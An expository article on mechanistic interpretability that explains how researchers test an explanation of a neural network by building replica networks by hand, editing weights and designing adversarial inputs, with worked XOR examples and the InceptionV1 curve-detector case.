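# Building and editing neural networks by hand as a test of understanding

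## Why researchers build networks by hand to test an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its explanations describe what each part of a network computes and how those parts combine to produce a behaviour. Some researchers test an explanation by using it to write the weights of a new network and checking whether that network does the same thing. They may also predict how a change to the original network will affect it and then make the change, or design an input that should cause the original to make a mistake. The practice took its present shape in 2020, when a team at OpenAI set the weights of several hundred artificial neurons by hand to reproduce the curve detectors of an image classifier.

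### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation, which the network works out afresh for every input. In an image classifier the calculation starts from pixel values and ends in a score for each possible label. To get a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

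$$a = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of zero. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, its activation is 2. If both inputs are 1, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. A neuron can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. In networks that process images, the link between two neurons is usually a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so a neuron can respond when one shape is above another but not when the same shapes are side by side.

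Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network. Training starts from random weights. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error on a batch of examples, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions the network performs well, but its developers have only a very large file of numbers, with no explanation of what they do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

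### Features, circuits and overlapping neurons

Much of the vocabulary for describing those mechanisms comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. In the essay, a feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons in one layer) responds to. For example, one family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation of the curve.

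A circuit is a set of features, plus the weights between them, that together carry out one computation. For example, a later layer of the same network has a neuron that responds to cars. Its incoming weights are positive for windows at the top of the image patch it covers and for wheels at the bottom. Those features and weights form a small circuit. Ablation means switching off part of a network, or fixing it at its average value, to see what changes. A researcher could ablate the wheel neurons by setting them to zero, then check whether the car neuron still responds to photographs of cars.

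In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from June 2020, Chris Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well. One obstacle is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and images optimised to excite it show whiskers, fur and shiny car bonnets with no common element. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

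A suggested cause of neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a neuron that responds specifically to cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

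The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy model that Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set out. The model squeezes a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of neurons $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

A small hand-built network can store three features in two neurons, with a bias of zero, by giving the features the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which lie 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the recovered list before ReLU is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, leaving $(1, 0, 0)$, which matches the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the result is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which has the correct features at half strength. All three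 features affect the first neuron, so no single label fits it, but anyone who writes down these six weights can explain why the recovery works and predict which inputs will degrade it.

### The criterion and its three forms

Researchers who build and edit networks by hand consider an explanation of a trained network adequate if it lets someone build the mechanism or change it precisely. This is an informal working standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes in a footnote that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". But Sharkey and colleagues use a similar definition of understanding. For them, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it.

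Researchers build networks by hand to test explanations because plausible explanations are easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard analysis picked out brain regions predictive of social emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues did the equivalent with BERT, a language model, by randomising its weights so that it had learned nothing and feeding it 300 film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier that they trained on those activations predicted the sentiment better than chance. They recommend running every method on a randomised copy of the network for comparison, and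 call even that a very low bar.

An explanation of a trained network can fit the evidence and still be wrong. Olah showed a neuron for which the most strongly activating images all contained dog heads. The same images would also fit a detector of snouts, or of some fur texture found only on heads, and Olah asked how anyone could rule those out.

To build a replica, a hand-built network meant to reproduce a particular mechanism in a trained network (the target network), a researcher has to choose between competing explanations of that mechanism. The label "dog-head detector" doesn't specify which earlier neurons feed the detector, with what sign and strength, or in what spatial arrangement. The builder has to set all of those numbers. Where the explanation omits one, the builder has to use zero or guess, and if the omitted part mattered, the replica misfires on inputs where the target network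 does not.

In an explanation-guided edit, the researcher uses the explanation to choose a change to weights or activations and states the expected effect beforehand. This requires more than an ablation does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (disturbing a part disturbs the behaviour) from causal role (what the part computes). They cite a warning from zebra finches, in which silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to it causes only a passing deficit. The immediate effect therefore reflects a shock to the rest of the system as well as the loss of the region. Similarly, later components in a neural network can partly make up for an ablated one. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation they attribute to a part and derive from it where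 an effect should appear, which quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) likewise calls for edits with verified outcomes and predicted side effects, which a vague explanation rarely specifies.

The remaining form is the circuit-derived adversarial input, which someone designs from knowledge of a circuit so that the network errs in a predicted way. Most explanations of neurons start from the examples in a particular dataset that activate the neurons most strongly, so the explanation can depend on the dataset. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which people gave the same directions in BERT dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Designing an adversarial input requires predicting what the network will do on something outside the dataset, including which absurd inputs it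 will accept.

This kind of prediction remains hard with current tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviours in language models and explains them by editing the prompt and observing the result. They had AI agents predict the outcomes of those experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The experiments changed prompts rather than circuits, so the result does not bear directly on replicas or weight edits, but it suggests that access to a network's internals can make an explanation more detailed without improving predictions.

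### Feynman, a radio and a microprocessor

The motto for this approach is a line that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." According to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, synthetic biologists repeat this line more often than any other Feynman quotation, as an expression of the engineer's drive to make things. Feynman was a theorist, and theorists create equations more often than objects, so the literal reading of "create" as building something comes in good part from the biologists.

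Biology also supplied a clear account of what goes wrong without such a test. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined his fellow cell biologists studying a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time from working radios. Somebody would find a wire whose removal stops the music, trace it to a long metal rod, and name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory would find a graphite object that matters in other radios and name it the Really Important Component. The laboratories would argue until someone found the switch that selects between the two components. The biologists would end up with a full catalogue of parts, connections and effects of removal, which would let them replace a component that had visibly burnt out. They would probably fail to repair a radio with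 several tunable components out of adjustment, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections would reveal the fault.

That last case is the one that applies to neural networks. Training an ordinary network changes its weights but not its wiring plan, so everything the network learns is a matter of tuning. A catalogue of important neurons therefore has the same limitation as the biologists' catalogue of important parts. Lazebnik proposed a formal, quantitative language like engineers' circuit diagrams, which record a component's value rather than its colour.

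In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it booted three video games. When they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors do generic work, such as forming part of an adder, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to that game. Other transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them directly helped set it.

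Jonas and Kording conceded that their choice of behaviours made the removals less informative than they could have been; a chip repeating a single arithmetic operation would have given cleaner results. They also said that understanding a part of a system means describing its inputs, transformation and outputs so accurately that an entirely synthetic component could replace it. By that standard, researchers who understand part of a trained network should be able to build a replica of it.

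Olah applied the demand to neural networks in a June 2020 lecture, part of an online tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR. After presenting a series of circuits in InceptionV1, he showed a slide reading "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and gave two answers. One was to edit a circuit and watch how the network's behaviour changed. For example, removing a detector for right-facing animal heads made the network misclassify animals that face right. The other was clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. The hand-built curve detectors were an example, with weights filled in by a small Python program.

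Three months earlier, Olah and colleagues had listed handwritten circuits as the last of seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves, alongside more traditional evidence such as responses to synthetic images. They had also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They acknowledged that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model. Olah told his 2020 audience that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged them to fully understand one.

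By 2025 tests of this kind were a recognised part of the field's methods. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions, and they complain that researchers have too often treated a description as a conclusion. One way to validate a description, they write, is to handcraft a network that reproduces the behaviour, as researchers did with the curve detectors. Another is to use the description to predict unusual failures, as with handcrafted adversarial inputs, which they trace back to 2019, or to predict what happens when a researcher switches a component off or on. They also discuss edits as a goal of engineering, citing a manual change to a large language model that had predictable high-level effects. Researchers can also use hand-built toy networks, whose mechanisms are known, to check the interpretability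 tools themselves. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard is for a method to beat rival techniques on real tasks, and they attribute the field's weak record on validation largely to the time and mental labour that validation takes.

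## What a working copy can prove in principle

When a hand-built copy behaves like the trained network it imitates, it is tempting to conclude that the trained network works the same way. Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The researchers set the copy's weights from their explanation, so the copy works as the explanation describes.
2. The copy gives the same outputs as the target network on every input that the researchers tried.
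3. Therefore the target network works as the explanation describes.

The premises can both be true and the conclusion false, because the target may use another mechanism that gives the same outputs. Together the premises do prove that the mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour. That is a real result, since a plausible explanation may fail to produce the behaviour once someone has to supply the numbers.

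In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine the same step in cognitive science, where researchers see a neural network perform a task much as people do and infer that people's minds run the same algorithm. This inference affirms the consequent (if P then Q; Q; therefore P), a fallacy that resembles a valid form of argument (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) retells their example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, although one is digital and the other analogue.

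To conclude that the target uses the mechanism, researchers need the further premise that rival mechanisms would have given different evidence. They can support it by comparing the intermediate steps of the copy and the target, or by trying edits and inputs on which the rivals should disagree. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in explanations. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it specifies at each layer closely match the network's own. For two networks, the equivalents are a behavioural match (same outputs on the inputs tried) and a mechanism match (same intermediate steps, and therefore the same response to edits and unusual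 inputs).

### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two ReLU networks that compute it, each with two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output):

$$A(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

$$B(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

In Network A, one hidden neuron counts the inputs that are 1, the other activates only when both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts twice the second activation from the first. Network B instead compares the inputs. One hidden neuron activates when $a$ is larger, the other when $b$ is larger, and the output adds the two activations.

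| $a$ | $b$ | A's hidden neurons | A's output | B's hidden neurons | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose A is the trained target, and a researcher who believes that A compares its inputs builds B as a copy. A and B give the same output for all four possible pairs of zeros and ones, so their behaviour matches perfectly, but the researcher's explanation of A is still wrong. Comparing the two networks' hidden activations would have revealed the error immediately.

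An unusual input can expose it too. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, network A gives $1 - 2 \times 0 = 1$, while B gives 0. But the networks agree whenever one input is 0 or 1 and the other is anywhere in between. Both give 0.5 at $(0.5, 0)$ and at $(0.5, 1)$, for example. A researcher who started from the four standard cases and varied one input at a time would therefore find no difference. To find a better test, the researcher can work out what the two accounts imply. A's output depends only on the sum of the inputs and B's only on their difference, so a pair of equal inputs with a sum of 1 separates the outputs as widely as possible.

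Edits can also distinguish A from B while the inputs remain zeros and ones. Changing A's output weight of −2 to −1 raises its output at $(1,1)$ from 0 to 1 and leaves the other three outputs alone, which turns XOR into "or". No change to B's output weights can do this, because both of B's hidden neurons are zero at $(1,1)$ and the output is therefore zero whatever the weights are. Adding a constant to the output wouldn't help either, because it would raise the output at $(0,0)$ by the same amount. A researcher who believed the comparing explanation of A would therefore predict that no such edit could produce "or", and changing the −2 to −1 would prove that wrong.

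Another kind of edit, called an interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run of a network into another. For example, we can copy the second hidden neuron's activation from a run on $(1,1)$ into a run on $(1,0)$. In A, the copied value is 1, and the output drops from 1 to −1. In B, the copied value is 0, which the neuron already held, so nothing changes.

The problem also occurs in trained networks, not only in ones invented to illustrate it. Trained networks that do modular addition (adding on a clock face) can use either of two different algorithms.

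### How much evidence an experiment can give

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, put a number on the difference between these kinds of test. They ask how much a single trial can tell a researcher about a claim such as "this network counts", and define

$$D^* = \max_w\ \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms for which the claim is false, $a$ ranges over the available experiments, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that goes to experiment $a$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how strongly a result of experiment $a$ favours $\theta$ over $\theta'$ on average. So $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates $\theta$ from the $\theta'$ that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials optimally. If $D^*$ is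 zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a researcher who accepts a probability $\alpha$ of a false conclusion needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

When network A's rival is B and the inputs are only zeros and ones, every KL term is zero, and so is $D^*$. In a less obvious case, He and colleagues compare a recurrent network of four noisy units, which feed back into one another, with a simple chain in which signals only move forward. The two have identical input–output statistics at the moment the experimenter reads the output, so trials on inputs and outputs give no evidence about which one is present. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has zero. This quantity comes from a theory of consciousness and depends on how much causal power a system loses when it is cut into parts. Recording one interior unit gives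 odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials to reach the same odds. He and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a forward-only counterpart of this kind.

Recording alone also has limits. In a five-unit network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those two units' reliabilities, so many mechanisms fit the data equally well, however long the experimenter watches. Setting one of the unrecorded units to a chosen value once is enough to distinguish them. This is a strong argument for editing a network rather than observing it for longer.

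An edit is informative only if rival explanations predict different results from it. A system can contain information that doesn't contribute to what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of human vision, where researchers can tell an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise. The usual test is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes, but the method of removal matters.

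Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that the value used to replace a neuron's activation can change the conclusion. He selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, an effect that carried over to new questions, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. These results are consistent with the neurons carrying the name of the capital, but the margin barely moved when Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they take on other capital questions. The neurons hold a nearly constant signal that the model relies on to answer, and he found no evidence that they hold anything about the particular city.

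### How many explanations pass the usual tests

Network B was a single rival, chosen by hand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count all the rivals in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation of a given behaviour meets a fixed set of criteria.

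Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which they trained to compute XOR on zeros and ones with a little random noise added. They searched it in two ways, each following a strategy that interpretability researchers use on larger networks.

One strategy is to find the relevant part of the network and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues listed every subnetwork with a path from input to output and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They went through each circuit layer by layer and tried to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. An assignment counted as a valid interpretation if every gate's output followed from the outputs of the gates that fed it. Interpretations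 that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 counted as one. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

The other strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of writing XOR as a combination of simpler gates and tried to match each intermediate gate to a group of neurons. They tested the matches with interchange interventions and counted a match as perfect if every swap changed the network's output exactly as the same swap would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Across both strategies, this tiny network had 45,702 explanations that met the criteria, most of them incompatible with one another.

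A closer look at one circuit shows where some of these come from. In another XOR network of the same size, a sparse circuit had 24 interpretations. In 12 of them a certain neuron is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1, and its neighbour is a NOR gate, which is on only when both are 0. In the other 12 the two gates trade places. The neuron's activation is high for no ones, lower for a single one and lowest for two, so it counts as NAND with a cut-off of −0.003 and as NOR with a cut-off of 0.321. Network A has a similar neuron. Its first hidden neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, which makes it an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. (In A the AND reading fails, because it leaves the output gate with too little information to compute XOR.)

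Some of the 45,702 explanations therefore come from the choice of vocabulary. "This neuron goes down as the number of ones goes up" covers both the NAND and the NOR readings, and a researcher allowed to use that description would not have to choose between them. Circuits that differ by only one connection are also counted separately. But the 85 circuits do not depend on any labelling of neurons, and they pass the same kind of test as a working copy. Each does the job when run alone, which shows at most that it is sufficient.

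The ambiguity increased with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Making a network compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

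Interchange interventions were the stricter of the two tests, but their results depend on how freely the researcher may match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In experiments with sufficiently flexible functions, they perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence to language models with random weights, which cannot do that task. Restricting the matching to linear functions removes the problem, but this relies on networks storing information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Someone who compares a replica with its target should therefore fix in advance which neuron corresponds to which and keep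 the correspondence simple.

It is harder to establish whether the same ambiguity affects large language models, because nobody can list all their circuits. A study by He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the same kind of who-receives-what task. At one threshold the answer depended on three attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 small and on two in each of the others, and at a stricter threshold the five differed among themselves. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Overwriting the full set made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of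 those, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce this effect.

Two further studies disagree about what such variety means. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits found with different inputs in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters had different structures but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) addresses the same concern but reports that the circuits it examined were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether circuit diagrams that look different describe different mechanisms.

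### Harmless differences and the level of detail

Some differences between a copy and its target should not count against the copy at all. Swapping network B's two hidden neurons, together with their weights, gives the same network in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million such orderings. Rescaling is just as harmless in a ReLU network. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of A's second neuron and halving its output weight gives

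$$A'(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a+2b-2)$$

which equals A for every input. A researcher who compared the weights and biases number by number would find four differences between A and A′, and none of them matters. Edits have to allow for this. In A the change from XOR to "or" replaces −2 with −1, but in A′ it replaces −1 with −½, so the sensible way to state the edit is to halve the second neuron's contribution.

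*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries in other designs. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each attention head compares positions in the text using two tables of weights, the query and key weights. Any invertible transformation of one table leaves the network's output unchanged if the other table is transformed to compensate. The individual numbers therefore mean little on their own, and a replica of an attention head only has to reproduce the combined effect of the two tables.

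Once these symmetries are set aside, behaviour can sometimes determine the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU network design with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has whole regions of weight settings where the complete function fixes every weight, up to reordering and rescaling. In those regions, a copy of the same design that matches the target's behaviour must also match its mechanism. But the behaviour would have to match on every possible input, including all the fractions, and replicas often don't have the same design because they are much smaller than their targets. The paper also finds regions where the weights remain ambiguous even though no neuron is superfluous, so trimming a network down does not guarantee a unique answer.

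Another question is how much detail an explanation should have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982: what a system computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how the algorithm is physically carried out. Among the XOR networks, A and B compute the same thing with different algorithms, while A and A′ use the same algorithm with different numbers. Whether A′ is a faithful copy of A depends on whether the builder meant to copy the algorithm or the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure the precision. It helps to settle both before comparing networks.

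Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron firing is a simple step in an account of a brain circuit but a mechanism in an account of ion channels, and neither account is the only correct one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on the researcher's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its computations over learned representations, and that researchers try to extract this explanation.

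The two positions are closer than they sound, because someone can accept that no level of description is privileged and still insist that a description at any one level is right or wrong. "Network A compares its inputs" is wrong at the level of algorithms, whatever the researcher's purpose. The existence of many levels also doesn't explain the result from Méloux and colleagues, who held the level and the behaviour fixed and still found conflicting explanations. It does help explain variation between networks. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components implementing it changed, so a coarse explanation may hold for many networks and a detailed one for only one.

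### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously. They point to classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

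The comparison works only for explanations that agree about everything, and A and B do not. As long as the inputs are zeros and ones and nobody edits the network, the comparing explanation predicts network A perfectly, so it is good enough for a user who needs only that. It will mislead a user who wants to turn A into an "or" gate or who feeds it sensor readings between 0 and 1. "Predicts and controls well" therefore needs a stated range of inputs and edits. The wider the range, the fewer rival explanations meet the standard, and the remaining ones differ only in ways that do not matter for the purpose. Applied strictly, the practical standard requires many of the same tests as the demand for uniqueness. Its own weakness is that a few successes prove little, because an edit can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

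People who do want a single explanation have no simple rule for choosing one. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, so the obvious rule of preferring the smallest circuit does not always work. It would also be odd to reject a quite different account because it needs one more neuron. The researchers suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They concede that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should show why.

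Researchers can also make a weaker claim, such as "some set of two attention heads carries the answer", which remains true if several such sets exist. He et al. tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, by intervening on the running models, and established 220 of them. A hand-built copy supports a similarly modest claim, that its mechanism is one way to produce the behaviour.

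### When the copy fails

A correct and complete explanation, built without mistakes, would produce a copy that matches the original. If the copy doesn't match, then the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or the builder made a mistake. This inference is valid, unlike the inference from a matching copy to a correct explanation, but it doesn't show which of these faults caused the mismatch.

Suppose a researcher explains that in network A one neuron adds the inputs, another responds to large sums, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. This is correct but omits the second neuron's bias of −1. A builder who sets that bias to zero gets $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, which gives 0, −1, −1 and −2 on the four inputs. The copy is right only for $(0,0)$, although the explanation lacked just one number. Philosophers of science call such an incomplete account a mechanism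 sketch, and Williams and colleagues recommend using behavioural data to develop these sketches.

An explanation can also be right about one mechanism and miss another that works alongside it. A network that averages the outputs of A and B also computes XOR. A copy of A alone would match this network on zeros and ones, but at $(0.5, 0.5)$ the copy would give 1 and the network would give 0.5. The counting explanation would fail this test even though it correctly describes half of the network.

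Sharkey and colleagues say that after a failed validation, researchers must improve either the way they divided up the network or their account of what the parts do. The builder of the faulty copy of A could look up the missing bias in the target, add it and run the comparison again. If the outputs and hidden activations then agree, the original account was incomplete. If the builder instead adjusts the bias until the four outputs come out right, those outputs can no longer test the explanation independently, even if the bias ends up at the same value, because they were used to set it. The builder then needs new inputs or an edit for an independent test.

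## The handwritten curve detectors of InceptionV1

Olah's hand-built curve detectors span five layers and imitate part of InceptionV1. Google researchers introduced InceptionV1 in 2014 and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The network is convolutional, which means it applies each neuron at every position in the image. Each neuron therefore produces a grid of activations that shows where its feature appears.

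The first five layers in the replicated pathway are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, 3a and 3b, and 3b contains ten neurons that respond to curves. The OpenAI team picked these neurons to settle a disagreement among researchers about whether the neurons of such a network have meanings at all. Most researchers accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. The team could also generate whatever curves they needed by computer, and they could trace every connection back to the input because there were so few layers in between. The work took months, though they had expected it to take a week.

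### What the curve neurons respond to

The team claimed that the ten neurons respond to curves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, that they do so for many radii, colours and textures, that they have no second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

Photographs alone could not settle the first claim, because many of the images that most strongly activated neuron 379 in layer 3b (3b:379) showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team therefore used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. Every run produced a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. The team also traced activations in particular photographs back to layer 3a. A neuron in 3b adds up its weighted inputs before ReLU, so multiplying each activation in 3a by its weight gives that activation's exact contribution.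 In the photographs that activated 3b:379, the contributions came from the curves.

The claim that the neurons detect only curves was harder to support. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11 per cent of cases, mostly at low strength, where images are difficult to classify. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But when the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's average output.

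The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise. They had some evidence for this, because tracing the contributions revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. But only one person labelled the images, and for only one neuron, and the team resolved doubtful cases in favour of their own hypothesis. They concluded only that any second function must be rare.

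The result was clearer when the team rotated an image. Each neuron's activation rose to a peak around its preferred orientation, then fell as the next neuron's activation rose.

The team ran their widest range of tests on curves they drew themselves, a method borrowed from visual neuroscience. They varied the radius and orientation and measured how each neuron's activation changed with both. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference. Gentler curves activated a neuron over a narrower range of orientations than tight ones, because a tight curve turns through more directions. Even a straight edge, which amounts to a curve of infinite radius, partially activated the neurons.

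That partial response could mean that the neurons respond to any shape that points the right way. The team tested this by drawing angles and rounding off the corner in stages until each angle became a curve. The strongest activation rose with each stage.

The maps also had wispy edges, where a barely visible change in the drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations. The team therefore called the neurons fragile and expected to find worse exploits among the many changes to individual pixels that they had not tried.

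### From edges to curves

To explain how the network computes these responses, the team had to read the weights between hidden layers. A weight of 0.3 from neuron 12 to neuron 379 can't be interpreted without knowing what neuron 12 responds to. *Visualizing Weights*, another article by members of the group, compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the engineer must invent names for the values in the registers. The team used each neuron's feature visualisation as its name, then laid out the grids of weights between two families of neurons side by side.

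Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, read a learned algorithm from those weights. It starts with Gabor filters, small detectors for edges at particular angles. The network combines these into rough line detectors, and then into proper line detectors by the third layer, conv2d2. It combines line detectors into early curve detectors in 3a, and combines both kinds into the curve detectors of 3b.

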